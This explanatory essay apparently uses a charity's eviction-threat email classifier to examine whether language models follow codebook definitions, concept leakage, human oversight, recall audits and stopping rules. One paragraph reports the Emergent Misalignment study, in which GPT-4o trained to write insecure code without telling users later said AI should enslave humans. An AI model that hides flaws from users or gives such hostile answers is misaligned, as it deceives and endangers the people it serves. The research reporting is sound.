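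A prompted language model can have a version of the two-rule problem. It may follow the caseworker's definition of an eviction threat or the term's usual meaning. The two agree on most emails, so a high score doesn't show which one the model is using. The difference matters when the charity changes its definition, for example to exclude mortgage repossessions.

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) tested whether language models follow a codebook's definitions, using three political science codebooks that cover protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos. Research projects define such categories differently. For instance, one project counts rallies in support of a cause as protests, and another excludes them. A model that ignores the definitions would label these rallies the same way for both projects.

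In one test, the researchers added a note to a category saying that it did not apply if the document discussed an elephant. They also added a sentence about elephants to the document. A model that follows the codebook should drop the label only when both additions are present. The two models tested, with seven and eight billion parameters, did poorly. They also did worse when the researchers replaced the category names with uninformative ones such as "LABEL_1" or swapped the names around, even though every definition was still included.

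Other results supported the same conclusion. After the researchers had removed the clarifications and examples from one codebook, the score improved when they also removed the definitions, leaving only the category names. In another case, a model put a sentence about education funding in the welfare category, although the codebook excluded education from that category.

Training the models on human-coded examples helped a great deal. It raised one model's F1 score on the Pakistani data from 0.53 to 0.82. Halterman and Keith present this training as a remedy for models that do badly with a codebook, but the higher score does not show that the model started to follow the codebook's definitions.

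In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined this using the same three collections. They moved each definition to a different category name, so that the definition of a protest might appear under "march". A model that follows the definitions should then label protests "march". The table shows a seven-billion-parameter model's results on 1,000 documents from each collection, averaged over ten rearrangements.

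| Collection | Followed the new definitions | Kept the original label | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 67% |

The researchers then trained two models on human labels from each collection. In all six cases, the ordinary F1 score improved and the models kept the original label more often, by 5 to 29 percentage points. The models followed the new definitions reliably more often in only one case, by 2 points. Much of the improvement from training may therefore come from imitating past coders. If the charity trained a model on last year's labels and then rewrote its definition, the model could easily keep applying the old definition.

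Examples in the prompt had a strong effect too. When Mishra and colleagues reassigned all the definitions but included examples with their old labels, the seven-billion-parameter model's F1 score under the new definitions was about 0.02. Relabelling those examples to match the new definitions raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70. The caseworker should therefore relabel the examples in her prompt whenever she changes the definition.

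A reader could fairly object that these tests are perverse. Nobody at the charity would write a definition of eviction threats and label it "raffle", and a human assistant given such instructions might also make mistakes. Real revisions usually change which borderline cases a category includes, and these swaps don't test that.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, made a more realistic change by having models look for toxic comments using definitions written for other collections, some narrower and some broader than the right one. The models responded to the definitions. The share of comments they called toxic was 7 to 12 percentage points below the true share with narrow definitions and 9 to 13 points above it with broad ones.

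But prompts were much worse at correcting mistakes. The researchers recorded the errors that nine models made when given only the name of the task, then added definitions, examples or both. These additions corrected 34.8% of the errors, but only 20.8% of those made with a stated confidence above 90%. People disagree about toxicity, so some of the remaining "errors" may be faults in the human labels. Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong, so the caseworker can't rely on it to tell whether her definition is wrong.

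Average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many individual answers change. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) reversed the order of the entries in a codebook for political events without changing the definitions. The average accuracy of four small models went from 61.9% to 62.5%, but 21.2% of their individual answers changed.

None of these experiments used the strongest models of 2026, which probably follow definitions better. But in a smaller test by Mishra and colleagues, even a 70-billion-parameter model followed the new definitions for only 24.5% of documents in two collections and for none in the third. The topic may also matter. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* reports that models fell back on their own understanding particularly in general tasks, while definitions helped more in specialised ones. "Eviction" is an everyday word,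 so the caseworker's model may fall back on its own understanding too. She can try the elephant test on it in a few minutes.

*What is a protest anyway?* (2025) argues that a more accurate model cannot remove the bias caused by an incomplete definition. If the charity's definition doesn't mention lodgers, even a model that follows it exactly may make the same wrong decision about them every time.

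### Named concepts that carry other information

The caseworker might try to control what a classifier bases its answers on by making it use concepts she has chosen. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes such a design, in which the model first predicts the concepts and then uses only those predictions to reach its answer. For the charity, the concepts might be "the sender rents their home", "the landlord wants them out" and "the email gives a date". If the model gets a concept wrong, she can correct that prediction and see how the answer changes.

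The concepts can carry information that their names don't suggest, because models usually pass them on as probabilities, which can hold more than a yes or no. Suppose the score for "the email gives a date" is 0.02 for a newsletter and 0.08 for a letter from a council tenant, although neither gives a date. Both scores mean "no", but the final stage could learn to treat anything above 0.05 as a sign of a threat. It would then be using the date score as information about councils.

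Researchers call this concept leakage. Training the two stages together can encourage leakage, because it can reduce the training error. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that concept scores encode information beyond the named concepts, and that the obvious remedies do not fully prevent this. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would stop this particular leak, since both emails would get a 0, but it might make the classifier less accurate.

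A caseworker who checked the tenant's letter would see that the model had correctly found no date. If she rounded the 0.08 down to 0, the classifier might stop selecting the letter, for a reason unrelated to dates. The sub-concept classifiers that Simard and colleagues recommend also pass their scores to a main classifier, so they could leak in the same way.

Training can also change how a model behaves on tasks unrelated to the training data. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure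 code for a computer security class. Labelling emails about housing is unlikely to have such an effect on a model, but if it did, a test on emails about housing would not reveal it.

### Whether people reviewing the output notice

Charities and companies often rely on a person to check what a classifier selects, and some laws require human oversight. Whether the reviewer notices a problem depends first on which emails she sees. If the classifier had learned the "council" rule, she would find only three or four threats in a batch of 50 and know at once that something was wrong. If it required both words, all 50 emails would be threats, and she would see no sign that the classifier misses 70% of the households.

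Even a perfect reviewer who spent about nine hours reading all 1,600 emails selected in the first example could only remove the false alarms, and recall would still be 60%.

Reviewers are also far from perfect. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments that compared people working with AI, people alone and AI alone. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If performance follows a bell curve, an average result from the combination would be worse than about 59% of the results from the better of the two alone.

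The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, working together improved performance, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced it. This is fairly encouraging for a caseworker who reviews the selections of a crude word-list classifier, because she can judge a single email much better than it can. It is less encouraging if she reviews a strong language model, because she may overrule its correct decisions and accept its mistakes.

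*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents find new experiments on human-AI collaboration, extract the results and update the averages. This more recent analysis also finds a loss, of 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. The interval overlaps substantially with the earlier one, so the difference is not clear evidence that human-AI combinations have become worse. Both analyses measure overall performance across many kinds of work, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a reviewer would notice that a classifier had learned the wrong rule.

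In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave crowd workers subjective labelling tasks, in which more than one answer can be reasonable. Some workers saw labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People often adopted the suggested labels, which significantly changed how many texts fell into each category. Language models also scored significantly higher when the researchers evaluated them against these labels.

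For example, suppose the caseworker labels 100 borderline emails without seeing the model's answers and agrees with the model on 60. If she sees the answers first, she might accept half of the 40 she would otherwise have disputed. Her agreement with the model would rise to 80%, even though the model is the same.

Several teaching tools can cause this problem. PICL and ICE show the teacher the model's guesses as she labels, which makes those labels a poor test. A teacher who checks Label Sleuth's batch of predicted positives also knows the model's prediction for every text in it. The charity could avoid this by mixing selected and unselected emails and hiding the predictions until the teacher has finished labeling.

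Suggestions probably have less influence when the right answer is obvious, and Schroeder and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that leave room for interpretation. A caseworker who reads that a landlord is changing the locks on Friday is unlikely to accept a suggestion that this is harmless, but she might well defer to one when the case involves a lodger or someone sleeping on a friend's sofa.

### What better tests need the teacher to suspect

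Besides reading outputs, the caseworker can change an email slightly and check whether the classifier's answer changes or stays the same as it should. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation, and researchers often call a collection of such near-identical texts a contrast set. For example, she can remove "council" from a threat in a few seconds. If the email is still a threat but the classifier no longer selects it, the classifier was relying too heavily on that word for this email.

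She can only try this if she already suspects the word "council". A program could instead delete each word in turn. For 30 threats of 100 words each, that means 3,000 altered emails, which a simple classifier can score in a fraction of a second. This would find any single word the classifier depends on. But deleting words won't turn an email about bailiffs into one about changed locks, so she still has to think of that kind of threat before she can write an example.

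Explanations can reveal causes that she had not suspected. With logistic regression, she can read the list of weights and see "council" next to "eviction". She then has to recognise this as an accident, which can be hard because councils are landlords and do evict people, so the word looks like a sensible one to use. She might realise her mistake only when she remembers how many people mention the council when they write in about their bins.

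A language model can explain its answers in words, which are easier to read than weights. Halterman and Keith recommend reading these explanations because they can expose mistakes, such as the model ignoring an exclusion in the codebook. They also warn that an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The caseworker would have to test any explanation she cared about, for example by changing the detail it mentions and running the model again. She also has to choose which emails to ask about, because she would learn little about how the model handles emails about changed locks from an explanation of a correct answer about bailiffs.

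Researchers can also look inside the model. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal numbers to estimate whether a concept is present. It can have fewer than 80 parameters and need little enough computation to run continuously. The researchers could watch the probe's score for ambition rise and fall as the model processed a story.

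Each probe needed a definition of the concept and between about 8,000 and 15,000 short examples, half with the concept and half without. A language model wrote the examples and another prompt checked their labels, but people first had to label at least 360 by hand to make sure the checks were reliable. At twenty seconds each, that would take the caseworker at least two hours per concept. She would also need access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell models usually do not provide.

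She could use a probe to find out whether the model's internal numbers contain information about whether an email is from a council tenant. That would not show that the model uses this information to decide what counts as a threat. Similarly, *UNMASK* found one pattern in the data that neither model relied on. She would have to change the email or the internal numbers to see whether the model's answer changed. She would also have to think of council tenants before anyone could build the probe.

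Sparse autoencoders, another method for looking inside models, do not need a list of concepts. They learn to split a model's internal numbers into many components, and researchers then work out what each one represents. This could reveal a concept that nobody had thought to test. But Abdelwahab and colleagues point out that users cannot choose which concepts they get, and that training an autoencoder can take more than a billion examples. Even if an engineer did this for the charity, someone would have to search a long list of components for those that should not affect a decision about eviction. If no component matched changed locks, she could not tell whether the model had not learned the concept or the autoencoder had failed to find it.

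## Classifiers in use, and what random samples can guarantee

The caseworker can draw a random sample of the emails her classifier rejects without suspecting any particular mistake. If the sample includes the man whose landlord is changing the locks, she learns about a kind of threat she hadn't thought to test for. If it includes no threats, she can calculate how many households the classifier might still be missing. Companies, lawyers and medical researchers have the same problem with classifiers they already use.

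### A compliment detector built in 135 minutes

A voice assistant needs an intent model, a classifier that recognizes what the user wants, for each thing it can do. Building one at Microsoft could take about half a dozen people several weeks. In *Rapidly scaling dialog systems with interactive learning*, Williams, Niraula and colleagues (2015) describe how one person did it with the ICE tool. This person designed small talk for Cortana, Microsoft's assistant, and had no expertise in machine learning. In 135 minutes, the designer labelled 2,254 utterances and built a classifier for compliments such as "Cortana you're great". About half the labelled utterances were compliments, whereas a random sample of the same size would have contained about 11.

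Microsoft deployed the classifier in the public service. It selected 1,160 utterances from a random sample of 144,000, and the researchers labelled all 1,160. Precision was between 97.7% and 99.9%, depending on how they counted ambiguous remarks such as "very nice".

They could not measure recall. In 512 random utterances they found one clear compliment and one ambiguous one. From the clear one alone, they calculated that compliments made up at most 1.1% of utterances. That is about 1,580 of the 144,000, so recall was at least roughly 72%. If the ambiguous one counted, the limit rose to 1.4%, or about 2,020 compliments, and recall was at least roughly 57%. That is good enough for small talk, where missing a compliment means only that the user doesn't get a witty reply.

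The classifiers Williams and colleagues built in the laboratory were less precise. One for questions about the length of films had a precision of 81%. It had trouble with "How long is Burger King open", because "Burger" and "King" are both film titles. Microsoft also let outside developers build intent models from their own labelled examples through a web service called LUIS.

### Lawyers who believed they had found 75%

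In a lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every document relevant to the other side's requests. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied lawyers and paralegals who searched about 350,000 pages by keyword. For each of 51 requests, the searchers revised their queries until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found about 20%.

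The searchers in Blair and Maron's study thought they were missing at most 33 relevant documents for every 100 they found, but they were missing about 400. To find what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron wrote much broader queries and sampled the parts of the collection where relevant documents were likely to be. In *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) calculated from the original data that about 80% of the retrieved documents were relevant. The searchers may have been so confident because most of the results they saw were good.

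Lawyers now often use continuous active learning, which ranks the unread documents and keeps updating the ranking as people read. The version that Cormack and Grossman describe works like this:

1. The reviewer supplies one relevant document, or a short description of the topic.
2. The program adds 100 random documents, temporarily labels them irrelevant, and trains a classifier.
3. The reviewer reads and labels the unread document with the highest score.
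4. The program removes the 100 random documents, draws another 100 and retrains. The reviewer then labels the next batch, and the batches gradually get larger.
5. The reviewer stops after finding enough relevant documents.

As with Label Sleuth, a few of the random emails may be threats wrongly labelled harmless, but this program discards those labels after each round. Unlike uncertainty sampling, this method selects the emails most likely to be threats, because a person is meant to read every threat. The locks email would start far down the ranking. It might rise after the caseworker has labelled other emails about landlords, or she might stop before reaching it.

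Cormack and Grossman compared this method with two others on eight legal tasks in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014). One of the others trained the classifier on documents chosen at random or found by search, and the other used active learning only until the classifier was ready. The continuous method generally found more relevant documents for the same amount of reading. In a 2015 ruling that Grossman and Cormack quote, a US judge relied on that work and said the choice of starting documents matters much less with the continuous method.

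Generative AI now competes with older machine-learning tools. A 2026 case study for the law firm Redgrave reported that a generative tool found 88% of the relevant documents in a collection of 45,004, and that an older machine-learning tool found 64%. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that the two figures measured different things, because the older tool got credit for a document only if junior lawyers also called it relevant, while the generative tool's choices counted without that review. The table gives each tool's recall with and without the junior lawyers' review, using an expert's labels as the standard.

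| Who has the final say | Generative tool | Older tool |
|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The tool alone | 88% | 97% |

The 97% is less impressive than it looks because it counts all 34,409 documents that the older tool put forward, about three-quarters of the collection. Junior lawyers lowered recall for both tools by rejecting 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant.

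Cormack and Grossman also trained a version of continuous active learning on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' labels, and it performed about as well as the generative tool. They developed the method, so they have an interest in this result. The comparison covers a single case. The expert's random sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the generative tool's true recall could be anywhere from 78% to 94%.

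### Screening studies and applying written policies

Systematic reviewers try to find every study on a question, such as whether a drug works. They often rank thousands of abstracts with a classifier and read from the top. They save work mostly by not reading the whole list, so they need to know when to stop.

A common rule is to stop after a certain number of irrelevant abstracts in a row. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, replayed 21 past reviews with a target of 95% recall. Stopping after 50 irrelevant abstracts in a row saved 41% of the reading on average, but missed the target in 39% of cases. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, replayed 81 reviews and tried many run lengths. Average recall with this kind of rule was only 34%. One reason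 is that the ranking can favor one group of similar studies, so the reader sees a long run of irrelevant abstracts before the classifier finds relevant ones in another group.

Many published reviews don't report how the reviewers decided when to stop screening. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews that had excluded some records without anyone reading them. The reviewers gave no stopping rule in 57 of these and discussed the possible bias or other limitations in only seven.

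Content moderators have started using language models that read a written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, available to download since October 2025, takes a policy and a text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than the model. A platform that uses such a model still has to find out how many forbidden posts the model lets through.

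### What 300 harmless emails can guarantee

Suppose the charity runs a later classifier on a larger archive. The classifier finds 4,000 threats, all of which the caseworker reads and confirms, and rejects 100,000 emails. She then reads a random sample of 300 rejected emails in 100 minutes and finds no threats.

If a share q of the rejected emails are threats, each email she draws has a chance of 1 − q of being harmless. The chance that all 300 are harmless is (1 − q)^300. To find the largest q that is reasonably compatible with her result, she sets this chance to 5%:

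(1 − q)^300 = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If more than 0.99% of the rejected emails were threats, she would have had less than a 5% chance of drawing 300 harmless ones. Her 95% upper limit is therefore 0.99%, or 994 emails out of 100,000. If the classifier found 4,000 threats and missed at most 994, its recall is at least 4,000 ÷ 4,994, or about 80%.

The result is very sensitive to what she finds.

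| Rejected emails read | Threats among them | Most threats missed | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 994 | 80% |
| 300 | 1 | about 1,570 | 72% |
| 300 | 2 | about 2,080 | 66% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 100 | 97.6% |

Reading 3,000 emails takes almost 17 hours. As a rule of thumb, if she reads n emails and finds no threats, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ n.

The 95% describes the method. If many charities used it once each, at most 5% of them would get a limit that was too low. The 95% is not the chance that this particular classifier missed fewer than 994 threats, which also depends on how good the classifier was likely to be before anyone checked it.

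The classifier in the first example rejected 98,400 emails, 800 of them threats. A random sample of 300 rejected emails would contain two or three threats on average, and has only about a 9% chance of containing none. Even if it contained none, the upper limit on missed threats would be 978 and the lower limit on recall would be 55%, which is consistent with the classifier's true recall of 60%.

The sample has to come from the rejected emails. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels on selected texts alone can't give any useful limit on the number missed. Two archives could have identical selected emails, while every rejected email is harmless in one and a threat in the other. Someone who reads only the selected emails can't tell the archives apart, so any limit valid for both must allow for every rejected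 email being a threat.

They also prove that no cleverer method can avoid most of the reading. To rule out m missed texts among N rejected ones, any method that works for every possible archive has to examine a number of rejected texts roughly proportional to N ÷ m, even if it uses the earlier labels to choose each text. To rule out 40 missed threats, like the 40 emails about changed locks, the caseworker would have to read about 7,100 rejected emails, which takes 39 hours, and find no threats.

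If she also can't read everything the classifier selects, she needs a second random sample to estimate how many threats it found. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which a program selects 30,000 sentences out of 100,000. A reader finds 100 relevant sentences in a sample of 500 that the program selected, and none in a sample of 300 that it rejected. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each sample, they conclude with 95% confidence that the program found at least 4,983 relevant sentences and missed at most 853, so recall is at least 85.3%.

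### Checking until the result looks good

Suppose the caseworker's first sample contains two threats. She adds a word list, retrains, draws another 300 rejected emails and finds one threat. She makes another change and tries again. On the fifth attempt she finds none, so she stops and reports a recall of at least 80%.

That guarantee is no longer valid. Suppose none of her changes helped, and the classifier still misses 1,000 threats among the 100,000 rejected emails, just over the limit. Each sample of 300 then has a 4.9% chance of containing no threats. If she is willing to try ten times, the chance that at least one sample contains none is 1 − 0.951^10, or about 40%, far above the guaranteed maximum of 5%.

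In legal and scientific reviews, reviewers commonly work until they think they are finished, then sample the unread documents, according to *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021). If the sample contains a relevant document, they use it as training data and carry on, and they stop the first time a sample contains none. This tends to overestimate recall, as does repeatedly checking progress against a single sample. Suppose every document in a huge collection is relevant, and a reviewer sets aside a random sample of ten and stops once the review has reached five of them. The reviewer will think recall is 50%, but on average it will be 5/11, or about 45%.

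Their solution is to fix the stopping point in advance so that repeated checking is harmless. For 80% recall with 95% confidence, the caseworker could start with a random sample of 14 threats and stop only once her review has reached all 14.

Just before she has found 80% of all the threats, the chance that she has found all 14 sampled threats is less than 0.8^14, or 4.4%. If any of the 14 is still missing then, she can't have stopped earlier, because the number she has found never goes down. She can therefore check after every email without increasing the risk of stopping too soon. A sample of 13 would not be enough, since 0.8^13 is 5.5%. She could use the same rule to set a classifier's cut-off, by lowering it until the classifier selects all 14.

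Finding 14 threats at random in the charity's archive would mean reading about 700 emails, which takes nearly four hours. Larger samples require more reading at the start, but she could stop before finding every threat in them, after 28 out of 30, 45 out of 50, or 135 out of 158. With a sample of 14, she has to find them all, and the last one can be very far down the ranking. It might even be a harmless email that someone labelled a threat by mistake. In one of Lewis and colleagues' tests, the most laborious review with a sample of 14 took 14 times as much work as the most laborious one with a sample of 30.

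Callaghan and Müller-Hansen use a different rule. At some point the reviewers stop following the ranking and read the remaining abstracts in random order. After each one, they calculate how likely it would be to find so few relevant abstracts if recall were still below the target. They stop screening when this probability falls below 5%.

One of their 21 reviews shows how much reading this can take. Of its 5,999 abstracts, 47 were relevant. When the reader had found 45 of them, recall was above the 95% target, but 5,029 abstracts remained and the reader could not know that only two of those were relevant. If three or more had been relevant, recall would have been below the target. To rule that out, the reader would need to read about 3,180 random abstracts without finding a relevant one.

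The rule missed its 95% target in 3.3% of the replayed reviews and saved 15% of the reading on average. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that they did not formally account for the repeated testing. Their results suggest that it does little harm in practice, but Lewis and colleagues have the stronger proof.

Repke and colleagues tested 15 stopping methods, and only a version of Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's never stopped before reaching its target. Müller-Hansen also co-wrote the comparison, though its code and simulation data are public. The method was cautious: with a 95% target, people who had reached the target still read an average of 34% of the remaining abstracts.

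Some researchers think that recall is the wrong target. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) points out that rules that certify recall don't account for the work certification takes. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping when the reader has enough information to answer the question. In reviews of medical test accuracy, this gave comparable results with substantially less reading. It makes sense when the goal is an average, because another study may barely change it. The charity needs to find individual emails, and each one it misses is from a household that doesn't get a call.

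The caseworker can also keep revising her classifier if she draws a fresh sample each time and plans for the number of attempts. For up to ten attempts, she could allow each one a 0.5% chance of error, for a total of at most 5%. A sample of 300 with no threats would then give an upper limit of 1.75% instead of 0.99%, and recall of at least 70%. To raise that minimum back to 80%, she would have to read about 530 emails each time.

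### When the guarantee no longer holds

A guarantee about total recall doesn't guarantee recall for any particular kind of threat. Suppose the caseworker reads 3,000 rejected emails, finds no threats and concludes that the classifier missed at most 100. The classifier could still have missed all 40 emails about changed locks. If she is worried about a particular group, such as people who write in poor English, she can sample rejected emails from that group separately.

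The calculation also assumes that she labels the sample correctly. In the legal case study, the expert rejected 61% of the documents the junior lawyers called relevant and accepted some they had rejected. Cormack and Grossman say such disagreement is not unusual and doesn't mean that either side was unreasonable. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews of prognosis studies* warns that manual screening decisions probably also contain mistakes because people get tired.

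The caseworker can allow for threats she fails to recognize if she knows roughly how often this happens. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the upper limit by the share of relevant texts that the reader recognizes. If she recognizes at least 80% of the threats she reads, the limit of 994 becomes 994 ÷ 0.8, or about 1,240, and the lowest recall falls from 80% to 76%. This correction won't help with a kind of threat she always mislabels. For example, if she thinks people staying on a friend's sofa are never at risk, she won't count them even if she reads every email in the archive.

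A sample of this year's archive also can't guarantee how well the classifier will work on next year's emails. If a change in the law gives eviction notices a new name, the classifier may miss threats that it would have found before. According to Simard and colleagues, a classifier that has run well for months can break because the texts or the definition change, a feature is no longer available, or a software update breaks the code. By then the people who built it may have left without writing down how they collected the data. At worst, the classifier keeps running although "no one can tell if it is performing as expected", and nobody wants to be responsible for turning it off.

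The guarantee covers one version of the classifier, so it ends when anyone changes a word list, a label, a cut-off or a policy. If the classifier uses a language model that another company hosts, that company may update the model without the charity doing anything. The caseworker can run the classifier on her old sample again to see whether any verdicts have changed. For a new guarantee, she needs a random sample of the emails that the new version rejects.

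If she uses threats from the old sample to improve the classifier, she can no longer test it on that sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that a classifier's builder learns something about where the missed texts are even from finding out whether it passed.

### Human oversight in law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. A program that a charity uses only to choose whom to call first would probably not be high-risk, but a similar program used to decide who can get emergency housing might be.

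Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

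These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law regulates.

Article 14 doesn't specify how overseers should look for mistakes. An overseer who understands the classifier well and stays alert could still read only the emails it selects, and so never see a household it missed. A random sample of the rejected emails would show the overseer some of those households, but the article doesn't specifically require one.

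In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He thinks the policies can make matters worse by giving false assurance. An agency can adopt a faulty system because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes, and that person may get the blame when it goes wrong. He proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

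Article 14 answers part of Green's criticism, since it mentions automation bias and makes providers responsible for designing systems that people can oversee. But knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. Oversight can also work when the person is better at the task than the machine, which the experiments on people working with AI support on average. Someone who can stop a bad decision may also help the person it affects, even if overseers miss many others.

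Green's criticism applies mainly to people who judge cases one at a time after seeing the algorithm's output. In a random audit, the caseworker can label emails without seeing how the classifier labeled them, and she doesn't have to catch every mistake to estimate how many there are. She still has to label the emails correctly, and someone at the charity has to act on what she finds.

The charity could also collect the kind of evidence Green asks for. A colleague could mix 40 emails that the classifier mislabeled into the caseworker's normal work, with those labels attached, and count how many she corrects. If she corrects only 20, the charity shouldn't assume that her checks will catch most of the classifier's mistakes.
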